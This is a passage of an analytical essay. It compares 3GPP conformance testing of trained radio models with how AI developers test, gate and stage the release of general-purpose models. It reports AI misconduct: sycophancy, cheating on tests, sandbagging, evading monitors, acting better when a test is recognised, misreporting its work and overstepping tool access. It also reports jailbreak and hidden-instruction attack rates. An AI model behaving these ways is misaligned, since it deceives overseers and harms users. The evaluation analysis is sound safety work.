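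The choice of measure matters a lot for beam prediction. Suppose a model picks the second-best of 32 beams, which is half a decibel weaker than the best. A test that counts only exact matches records a failure, although the phone receives just 11 percent less power. RAN4's candidate measures therefore include one that counts a prediction as correct if the chosen beam is within a set number of decibels of the best.

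Where an older method exists, RAN4 uses its performance as the baseline. For channel reports, it starts from an existing test that compares the data rate when the base station uses the settings the phone recommends with the rate when it chooses settings at random. If the phone gets 150 megabits per second with the recommended settings and 100 with random ones, the ratio is 1.5, and the phone passes if that exceeds the required value. RAN4 can use the same test for a trained model as for the method it replaces. The baseline is less clear in conditions for which 3GPP never set a requirement.

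The draft also says that tests should prevent a device from managing to "pass the test but perform poorly in the field". This is a danger with a fixed scenario because the tests use simulated radio channels by default, and 3GPP publishes the formulas for simulating them. A manufacturer could train its model on the same kind of channel that the tester uses, and the model might then do worse on a real street. RAN4 allows for data from live networks as a check, but decides case by case whether to use it.

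Its other remedy is to test for generalisation by running the same function under several conditions. The model should reach a minimum level of performance in the chosen conditions and not become significantly worse in others. RAN4 lists eight things that might vary, including the phone's speed, the carrier frequency and the layout of the base station's antennas. Even two settings for each would give 256 combinations. The draft requires at least one test for each ability that a phone declares, and leaves the definition of "significantly" worse to later work. In a discussion at 3GPP, the Korea Testing Laboratory added that the performance of trained models varies randomly, so one run may not be conclusive.

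### Who supplies the other half of the test

Compressing channel reports is harder to test because the phone's model works only with a compatible model in the base station. An encoder in the phone compresses a description of the channel into a short string of bits, and a decoder in the base station reconstructs the description. Training the two together determines what the bits mean, so a decoder trained separately may produce a meaningless description.

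In one of RAN4's trials, the description consisted of 832 numbers: a real and an imaginary part for each of 32 antenna ports in each of 13 slices of the frequency band. The encoder reduced these to 32 numbers and rounded each to one of four levels, which takes two bits, so the whole report came to 64 bits. The original numbers took up 26,624. (Phones already shorten their reports by a method that 3GPP specifies, so the saving over present practice is much smaller.)

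RAN4 scored the reconstruction by squared generalised cosine similarity. Huang, Wen and Li (2025), in *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN*, give the formula for it:

SGCS = |w̃ᴴw|² / (‖w̃‖²‖w‖²)

Here w is the true description as a vector, w̃ is the reconstruction, and ᴴ marks the conjugate transpose, needed because the numbers are complex. The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, if the true vector is (1, 0) and the reconstruction is (0.8, 0.6), the score is 0.64.

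To test a phone's encoder, a laboratory needs a decoder, and 3GPP considered four possible suppliers.

| Supplier of the test decoder | In its favour | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phone maker | Little to specify; the maker knows the decoder fully | Laboratories may have to install and check many decoders |
| Network equipment maker | Little to specify | The most complex testing; someone must check that the decoder is good enough for a sound phone to pass |
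| 3GPP, which publishes a complete decoder | One decoder for every phone; simple testing | The most specification work |
| Test equipment maker, following a 3GPP specification | One decoder per equipment maker; simple testing | Much specification work; the equipment maker has to train a model, and results may differ between makers |

If the phone maker supplies the decoder, it could pass the test by training a perfectly matched encoder and decoder, then sell a phone that has to work with someone else's decoder. A network maker's decoder would presumably be more realistic, but a phone might pass with Nokia's and fail with Ericsson's.

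#### The trials

The companies tested only the last two options. To test a published decoder, they froze the weights of decoders that some of them had trained, and the others trained encoders to match. The pairs functioned, but when each frozen decoder had been trained on one company's data, scores varied by as much as 30 to 50 percent, depending on whose data the companies used for training and testing.

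They then pooled data from MediaTek, Ericsson, Vivo, Oppo and Nokia and trained a decoder on the mixture.

| Data for training the encoder | Data for the test | Scores compared with the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled | Pooled | −2% to +1.4% |
| Company's own | Pooled | About ±4% |
| Company's own | Company's own | About −40% to +13% |

Without outlying results, the last range shrinks to between −8 and +5 percent, so a few poor matches account for most of the range. Still, the companies' data didn't match even though they had all generated it from the same written assumptions, down to the height of the base station's antenna and the share of users indoors. For a trained component, 3GPP may therefore have to standardise the data itself, which it has never needed to do for a paging test.

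The trials tested only whether companies got similar scores, not whether those scores were good enough for a real network. The results also suggested that a test decoder could favour some phone designs. Many companies found that the simplest type of encoder did worse with a frozen decoder that Samsung had trained alongside a more complex encoder. Training a decoder with several types of encoder seemed to help, though not in every company's results.

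#### What members settled

For Release 19, members specified only functions that use a model on one side of the radio link, because these need no test decoder. In June 2025 they approved a Release 20 work item on compression. Huang, Wen and Li describe a plan for RAN4 to develop conformance tests with a standard test decoder, which suggests one of the last two options.

The August draft didn't choose between the two options. It concluded that test equipment makers could build the decoder themselves if 3GPP fully specified its structure and everyone trained on the same data, perhaps with some validation of the result. Under those conditions the options would be similar, since 3GPP would publish nearly everything except the trained weights. The draft left the required performance to be decided in the Release 20 work.

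3GPP generally doesn't hold up a release for tests, but compression is a partial exception. Members spent Release 19 studying how to test it, whether it performed well enough, and how rival companies could train matching models. It is unclear how much the testing problem alone delayed compression, because when two models have to match, asking how to test them is nearly the same as asking whether they will work together.

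### Watching a model in use and turning it off

A model that passes in the laboratory may later run under new conditions, for instance because an operator has changed its antennas. 3GPP has therefore added controls that work while the phone is in use.

The network can give the phone an identifier that stands for relevant conditions on the network side. The phone checks this identifier, its own condition and its available models, then reports which of its trained functions apply. According to 3GPP's general description, if conditions change and an active function no longer applies, the phone reports this but doesn't deactivate the function itself. The network should then switch it off.

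The network also starts monitoring a phone's model and decides what to do about the results. The phone can send its measurements for the network to assess, or calculate a performance figure and send that. Huang, Wen and Li describe another method for channel prediction, in which the phone scores its own predictions and sends a warning if the score stays below a threshold for a set number of checks in a row. This uses less radio capacity, but the network has to trust the phone's scoring. 3GPP may set tests for the accuracy of the figures phones calculate.

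If a model does badly, the network can switch to another model or fall back to the method that phones used before. If a beam predictor fails, the phone loses some speed or battery life while it goes back to measuring more beams. RAN4 also plans to test these controls, and may limit how long a phone can take to activate a model or fall back. These tests are closer to ordinary conformance tests, because the specification can state exactly what the phone must do when the command arrives.

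#### Models that change after sale

Montojo said that 3GPP had so far assumed in its work on the radio link that models would be fully trained and would not keep learning in use. But a manufacturer may still send out a new version of a model, and a phone that passed its tests could then be running a model it wasn't tested with.

RAN4 considered two remedies. One was to validate each new model before phones activate it, taking into account the hardware it will run on. The other was to let phones start using the model while the network monitors its performance. RAN4 gave priority to monitoring, probably because formally testing every small update would be slow and expensive. Users may therefore be the first to encounter a bad update. That seems an acceptable risk for a beam predictor, provided that the monitoring works. But other groups are responsible for designing the monitoring, and RAN4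 had not decided which requirements to set for the phone's part in it.

### Designing 6G features for testing

3GPP requires 6G features to be testable, which makes its groups think about tests earlier. 3GPP's *First 6G RAN study approved* (2026) lists testing and conformance among the requirements and technical principles in TR 38.914, the study of 6G radio scenarios that members approved in June 2026. 3GPP's RAN4 first discussed 6G testability in October 2025, and its topics included testing trained models over a radio link and lessons from 5G.

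The rule should stop members from agreeing on a function and finding out later that no laboratory can observe it. But TR 38.914 sets few thresholds for passing a test. *From 6G Scenarios and Requirements to Design Drivers* (Baeza and Chatzinotas, 2026) explains that TR 38.914 mostly expresses its requirements as qualities rather than fixed numbers, partly because rigid targets proved hard to meet across so many different settings.

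Montojo expects trained models to be part of Release 21 from the start, and sees potential for 6G specifications to be less "watertight" so that companies can tune some functions from data. A looser specification gives a trained model more room to improve on the old method, but it leaves testers with fewer definite statements to check, so they will probably have to rely more on measured performance.

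### What carries over to general-purpose models

Test decoders pose much the same problem as harnesses in ARC-AGI-3. A tester has to fix the decoder or harness to make results comparable, but can't assume that the model will perform the same with a different one. Varying the conditions, monitoring after launch and testing whether the off switch works would also make sense for a chatbot.

The baseline comparison is harder to apply to general-purpose models. RAN4 can test whether a phone gets more data through than it would with the old method, because everyone agrees what a channel report is for. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and an improvement in one is weak evidence about the others. No one worries about hidden abilities in a beam predictor, either. RAN4's tests check for a minimum level of performance, so they offer no method for showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

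Monitoring is also easier on a network. A base station can check a beam prediction almost at once by having the phone measure the beams, but an AI company may never learn what a user did with an answer about a pathogen. A phone can easily fall back on the older method, which is still available and does the same job. An AI company that keeps its previous model running can send users back to it, but they then lose all of the new model's improvements, including those that caused no problems.

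## What tests of general-purpose AI models can establish

Premise 3 is that tests can show that a model does what it should and lacks capabilities it should not have. In RAN5's paging test, the simulator sends a page containing the phone's identity, and the phone answers. This shows both that the phone can answer a page and that it normally will, because the modem runs the same code on a live network as in the laboratory. With a general-purpose AI model, testers have to investigate separately whether the model can do something and whether it normally will.

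### Ability, behaviour and safeguards

Testers want to know, for example, whether a model can break into computers, whether it would ever do so without being asked, and whether its safeguards stop people who do ask. The answers can differ widely for one model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model launched in September, says that Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step guidance. But Astra never attacked computers outside its assignment in the test that tempted it to.

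| Question | How testers approach it | A result for GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can the model do it? | Set the task with good tools and prompts | Reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks, the first OpenAI model to do so |
| Will it do it unasked? | Give it ordinary work with chances to overstep | Unintended harmful outcomes in 3.4% of simulated office tasks |
| Do the safeguards hold? | Attack them repeatedly | Hidden malicious instructions worked within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios |

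The office tasks were deliberately tricky, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. The 3.4 percent figure is for the model without the standing instructions on when to ask the user for approval, and the figure with them was 3.0 percent.

Confusing a model's abilities with its trained behaviour, or its behaviour with the effects of external safeguards, can lead to bad decisions. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens may score zero on a test of what it knows about them, and a tester could mistake those refusals for ignorance. Similarly, OpenAI runs many of its behaviour tests with the surrounding filters and monitors switched off, so that a good result can't be due to them.

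### Drawing out what a model can do

One genuine success proves that a model has an ability. If a model writes a working exploit, it has shown that it can do so, even if its other attempts fail. Testers have to check that the success is genuine, since the model may have seen the answer in training or found a way to cheat. METR found many cases of cheating when it tested GPT-5 before its launch (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025).

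A model's failure on a test is much harder to interpret than its success, as GPT-5.6 Sol's jump from 13 to 95 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games showed. A model may fail because it lacks a good prompt or tool, or because it refuses the task. It might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

Testers therefore try to draw out a model's full ability, which they call elicitation. They put worked examples in the prompt, let the model reason at length, give it tools, and rephrase the question. They may use a copy that the developer has trained not to refuse, or train the model further on the task. They also let it try many times. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of success on each independent attempt. A tester who tries ten times has an 82 percent chance of seeing only failures, while an attacker who tries 200 times has a 98 percent chance of at least one success.

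Testers eventually run out of time, money or ideas. If they haven't found an ability by then, they have shown that they couldn't elicit it with that much effort, but someone who puts in more effort or has a better idea still might.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the companies that build these models, describes three common ways of assessing dangerous abilities, including relative and bottleneck assessments. A relative assessment compares a new model's scores with those of a model the developer has already judged. A bottleneck assessment tests for one ability that experts think attackers lack, such as skill at laboratory work. If the model can't supply it, the developer can argue that attackers still can't carry out the whole attack, provided the experts chose the right bottleneck.

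In a threat simulation, novices attempt a harmless imitation of much of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare how many succeed. This gives the most direct evidence, but it is slow, and small groups give uncertain results. Suppose two of 20 novices succeed without the model and five of 20 succeed with it. The success rate has more than doubled, but if the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in five. A developer would need many more novices to tell whether the model helped, and by then it may have a newer model to test.

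### What 3,000 clean trials are worth

For behaviour and safeguards, testers mostly want to know how often something goes wrong. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is

(1 − p)^n

The usual 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which the chance of a clean result falls to 5 percent. For 3,000 trials, that value is almost exactly 0.1 percent. A convenient approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials.

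| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day the bound allows at a million uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be below this bound, or even zero, but 3,000 clean trials can't distinguish zero from a rate of 0.1 percent, which would produce about 1,000 failures a day at a million daily uses. A million uses a day is modest for a popular chatbot. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each used it only once a week, that would be about 71 million uses a day, and a failure rate of 0.1 percent would mean about 71,000 failures a day.

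A thousand failures a day would be a nuisance if the answers were merely clumsy, but a disaster if they were usable answers about making a pathogen. To show with 95% confidence that a model used a million times a day would fail no more than once a year on average, a developer would need about 1.1 billion trials without a failure.

#### Why real use is not a random sample

The calculation also assumes that the trials are a random sample of what users will do, which they never quite are, partly because test prompts often resemble each other. If a developer makes 3,000 prompts by rewording each of 30 scenarios a hundred times, and a flaw depends on the scenario and not the wording, the test is equivalent to only about 30 trials, and the upper bound is close to 10 percent.

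Test designers also choose hard cases. OpenAI builds many of its safety tests around conversations that its earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates are not representative of normal traffic. Such a test may overstate how often a model fails, but it may also miss failures in situations that nobody thought of.

Attackers make the sample even less random because they search for prompts that work and share them. A prompt that ordinary users would write once in a billion conversations can become common the day after someone posts it online. In OpenAI's tests of hidden instructions, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attacks. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 19 percent chance of getting through at least once in 100 tries and an 88 percent chance in 1,000.

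Two of OpenAI's behaviour tests show that a good result can carry over poorly even to a similar situation. Both measure whether a model tries to get round an obstacle. When a second model had just blocked one of its actions, GPT-6 Astra never tried to get round the block. When the obstacle was an error message or a content restriction in the software it was using, Astra tried to get round it in 19 percent of runs.

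Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

### The GPT-4o update that passed

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the update within days because the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that the model uncritically praised virtually any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans.

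The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

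OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the launch. Results were generally good on automated tests of areas such as mathematics, programming and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and did not cover flattery. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

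Experienced staff had also talked to the model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because a few people were uneasy. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call".

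No launch test measured flattery, even though OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI also admits that it hadn't focused on how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Its Model Spec discouraged flattery, so the company had written down the right behaviour in advance, as premise 2 requires, but it had no test for it. 3GPP, by contrast, has a working group whose job is to search the specification for every "shall".

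The A/B test was a poor substitute because one of its measures, how often users pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down, was also part of the reward in the new training. A model that had learned to please people would do well on both. RAN4 has a similar concern about manufacturers training a beam predictor on the same simulated channels that the laboratory will use in its tests.

#### The rollback and what OpenAI changed

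OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI could restore it because the weights were on its own machines. The rollback could not help people who had already acted on the model's encouragement.

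OpenAI then said that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. It also promised to block launches based on staff members' judgement, even when A/B results looked good. It said it would let volunteers try some versions before the general launch, announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

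### The model that OpenAI held back

Seventeen months later, OpenAI's tests did stop a launch. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters reported the news the same day in a story that CNA republished as *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

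*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), an article in the *Wall Street Journal*, explains why OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was worse than its predecessor at being honest about what it had or hadn't done and at asking permission before going ahead. She said it sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI decided to put its effort into making later models safer.

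Both faults were behavioural, of a kind that OpenAI had only tracked before the GPT-4o episode. By September 2026 it had tests for them and the predecessor's results for comparison, so nobody had to weigh a vague feeling against good numbers. The company had a strong commercial reason to go ahead, so this is fairly good evidence that a test can block a release.

Stopping GPT-6.1 is weaker evidence that the release tests catch most of the faults they should, because outsiders hear about the faults that tests detect but have to discover the others themselves. Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in November, often overreaches. This sounds rather like one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1, though probably milder.

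### When a model recognises the test

Models can sometimes tell a test from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling the two apart and people scored 0.92, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. A pass may therefore show only how a model behaves when it has recognised a test. The statistical bound depends on the model behaving the same way afterwards, so it may not apply.

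The AI news site Transformer called GPT-6 Astra remarkably aware of being evaluated and raised the possibility that it had behaved well in order to pass. OpenAI says the model's alignment results should be read alongside its findings on this awareness.

One remedy is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. METR used AI software to review GPT-5's reasoning in 2025 and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. But this approach works less well if the reasoning becomes less informative. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade its monitors, it could underperform without detection. Those results come largely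 from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that it does so unasked.

Testers can also make the test more like real work, which gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own employees' programming tasks, and monitors flagged about half as many serious problems as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI's employees don't use the model the way its customers do, and the company treats the result mainly as evidence about use inside OpenAI.

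### Why better models are harder to measure

Even honest, fully elicited performance is becoming harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports this difficulty from METR's November evaluations of public models, along with rapid improvement in the models' abilities relevant to AI research. A test that the best models nearly always pass can't show which of them is better or how much more they can do.

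The obvious response is to set longer tasks, as METR has done, but these take a long time to calibrate. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. If three skilled people each spend 40 hours on every task, a set of 50 tasks takes 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Testers can estimate the times instead, but the ratings will be somewhat less accurate.

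Other tasks, such as writing a research plan, are hard to score whatever their length, because the results can't be checked automatically as a program can. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that models are still weaker at judgement than at programming, but the scores depend on the judgement of a few experts, who may disagree.

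The tasks a developer can check are not always the ones that matter most in a release process. For example, a developer can easily measure whether a model writes correct code but might still know little about how well the model would plan a long attack.

### What tests can still rule out

Testing can still find common failures quickly. If a model fails 5 percent of the time, a tester has a 99.4 percent chance of seeing at least one failure in 100 independent trials. The flattery in GPT-4o seems to have been far more frequent than that, so a few dozen well-chosen conversations would probably have exposed it. OpenAI missed it mainly because it lacked the right test, not because it ran too few trials.

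Tests also let a developer compare a new model with an old one, even if neither score means much alone. On a benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks, the attacks' estimated success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5 percent for Astra. OpenAI also re-runs jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that old weaknesses haven't returned.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, if a new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than a model the developer has already judged safe without special safeguards, the developer can infer that the new one is also acceptable to launch without them. If it scores about the same as a model that needed safeguards, the developer can apply the same ones. For the comparison to be fair, the developer has to use the same prompting methods for both models, keep test answers out of the training data, and run the tests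 several times with varied wording. The forum also warns that a qualitatively new ability, such as operating a computer, may need separate assessment even if the model's ordinary scores are lower.

Comparison with earlier models works best for models behind the frontier. When a model scores higher than every predecessor, the comparison shows that it is more able, but not whether it has become dangerous. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmarks can usually rank models but can't measure how much better one is, because a small rise in score may reflect a huge gain in ability or almost none. A ranking is often more useful for behaviour and safeguards. For example, OpenAI could see that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less honest than its predecessor without an absolute scale of honesty.

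Premise 3 is therefore about half true. Tests can show how often a model does what it should in the conditions tested, and that it is no worse than its predecessor at the things that were measured. They can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and the best available substitute is a statement of how hard particular testers tried to find one. A gate for AI models could require all of this evidence, but a model that passed might still have a dangerous ability, so the developer would also need to limit who could use the model and be able to withdraw it.

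## Ways to release an AI model in stages

Premise 4 is that a developer can hold back a capability that fails and release the rest. A phone maker can do this with an optional 3GPP feature by leaving its code out of the phone and not declaring support for it. AI developers have no separate code to leave out, but they can still release a model gradually by publishing smaller versions before the full one, starting with a few trusted users, blocking certain functions, or running the model as a hosted service before publishing its weights.

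### GPT-2, one size at a time

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text for its time. OpenAI feared that people would misuse the full model, for example to generate fake news, so it published only a version with 8 percent as many weights. In May it adopted what it called a staged release and began publishing larger versions.

| 2019 | Number of weights | Share of full size | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
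| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million | 8% | |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a Cornell University survey of readers. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the time between releases let the company analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI watched how people used the published versions and let four universities and institutes study the full model. Cornell studied whether readers believed the model's text, the Middlebury Institute how terrorists might use it, the University of Texas whether software could detect its text, and the University of Oregon its biases. In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the half-size model, could change its plan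 to publish the full model.

Some of the findings were worrying. In one group of Cornell's readers, 72 percent judged hand-picked GPT-2 news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. Middlebury's researchers showed that GPT-2 could produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies after further training on them.

Detection didn't work well enough either. OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector would probably need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate, but its own detector caught only about 95 percent of the full model's text. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by GPT-2, and the detector wrongly flags 5 percent of human posts. The detector would catch 9,500 of GPT-2's posts but wrongly flag 49,500 human posts, so about five out of six flags would be wrong.

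OpenAI published the full model in November anyway. Readers found it only slightly more credible than the half-size version, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, just some discussion of spam and phishing. The intervals between releases had given the company time to learn, but it had set no condition for publishing the next size.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five outside groups that had replicated GPT-2. An undergraduate in Munich announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish a full-size copy on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but he later dropped the plan. Two master's students at Brown University, with no previous experience of language models, did publish one. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued the computing at about $50,000. They argued that withholding the model protected little because so many people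 could replicate it, and that such models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that the training data they assembled was still being downloaded close to 500,000 times a month.

OpenAI's schedule ran for nine months, but the public had an equivalent of the full-size model after about six. In November OpenAI acknowledged that others had published larger models since August, and said it had kept to its plan in order to provide a test case of a complete staged release.

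Reactions to GPT-2's staged release were mixed, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staging had not been particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but might set a precedent. That assessment seems about right. Nobody can tell whether the delay prevented misuse or GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing, and OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely once models wrote more reliably.

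OpenAI also couldn't use model size to hold back one ability without weakening others. People were using GPT-2 to correct grammar and complete code, and a smaller version is generally worse at those tasks as well as at propaganda.

### From a hosted service to open weights

OpenAI could not reverse any stage of GPT-2's release, because it published the weights each time. The governance researcher Toby Shevlane introduced an alternative called structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) summarises this as offering a model's capabilities through a controlled interface, so that the developer can enforce its rules, monitor use and withdraw access.

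Irene Solaiman, lead author on OpenAI's GPT-2 report, later arranged the options along a scale in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The scale runs from a fully closed model through staged release, hosted access, a programming interface and downloadable weights to a fully open model. Outsiders can study and adapt a model more freely toward the open end, but the developer has less control over what they do with it.

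A developer can further restrict access to a model only while no one else has the weights. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Solaiman notes that serious research on a system's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

Publishing the weights also makes earlier safety tests less informative. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, using less than $200 of computing. A test of the original model doesn't show what an altered copy will do, and the developer may never learn that the copy exists.

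### Trusted users first

With a hosted model, a developer can also choose who gets it first. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and gave access only to organisations that could use it for defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic hoped they would fix the worst flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable model.

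The restriction apparently failed on the day of the announcement. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes a handful of people in a private online forum who gained access that day and kept using the model, though reportedly not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

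Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain, were slower to benefit. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

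Bruce Schneier, a security expert, complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic explains that it was still early in the 90 days maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public, and that publishing details sooner would help attackers. These are reasonable grounds for secrecy, but without the details, outsiders couldn't check how much the head start had achieved.

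Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found it ahead, but not by a wide margin. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards, in late April, a few weeks after Anthropic's restricted launch. As with GPT-2, one developer's delay achieved less because others were close behind.

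Anthropic then extended access to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and on 9 June it released a public version, Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. As late as 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company had strong enough safeguards. The usual 90 days for a flaw reported on the day of the April launch would have ended in early July, about a month after the public release.

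Anthropic chose its own partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, partly so that testers could publish unflattering results without fear of losing their access. Adding such a board seems useful, especially when the early users are also the main outsiders who can report what a model can do.

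#### Three levels of permission at OpenAI

OpenAI instead gave everyone GPT-5.5, then relaxed the safeguards for people whose identity and purpose it had checked. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels.

| Access | Who it is for | Request for an exploit of a published flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, default | Everyone | Refuses, or offers a safe alternative such as a version scanner |
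| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Vetted defenders | Writes the exploit for a test environment, but won't run it against a live target |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group with stricter checks, such as authorised penetration testers | Also builds a procedure for attacking an authorised live target |

OpenAI says it trained this first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, and didn't intend it to be much more capable. Each successive level therefore gives users more permission to use an ability that all three versions have.

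### Blocking a function

Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When a Fable user sends a request, classifiers check whether it concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. If so, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

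Anthropic deliberately made the blocking too broad so that it could release the model quickly and narrow the safeguards later. Most users would hardly notice, but a biologist would run into the classifiers constantly, since they catch most questions about biology and chemistry. *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the November versions of the two models scored 74.6 percent with Fable's safeguards and 75.3 percent with Mythos's on a benchmark of scientific research tasks.

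The safeguards also seem fairly strong. With the classifiers on, Fable made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive cyber skills, though nobody tried to evade the safeguards in those tests. In a bug bounty, participants spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request, and found none. But AISI made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely.

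Because the classifiers cover separate subjects, Anthropic can turn each one off separately. It gave Glasswing partners the model without the cyber safeguards, and planned to give selected biologists a version with the cyber safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones. The split between vetted and public access has lasted, apart from an interruption the US government imposed in June. In November, Mythos 5.2 was still available only to vetted organisations, while the public could use the same weights under the name Fable 5.2.

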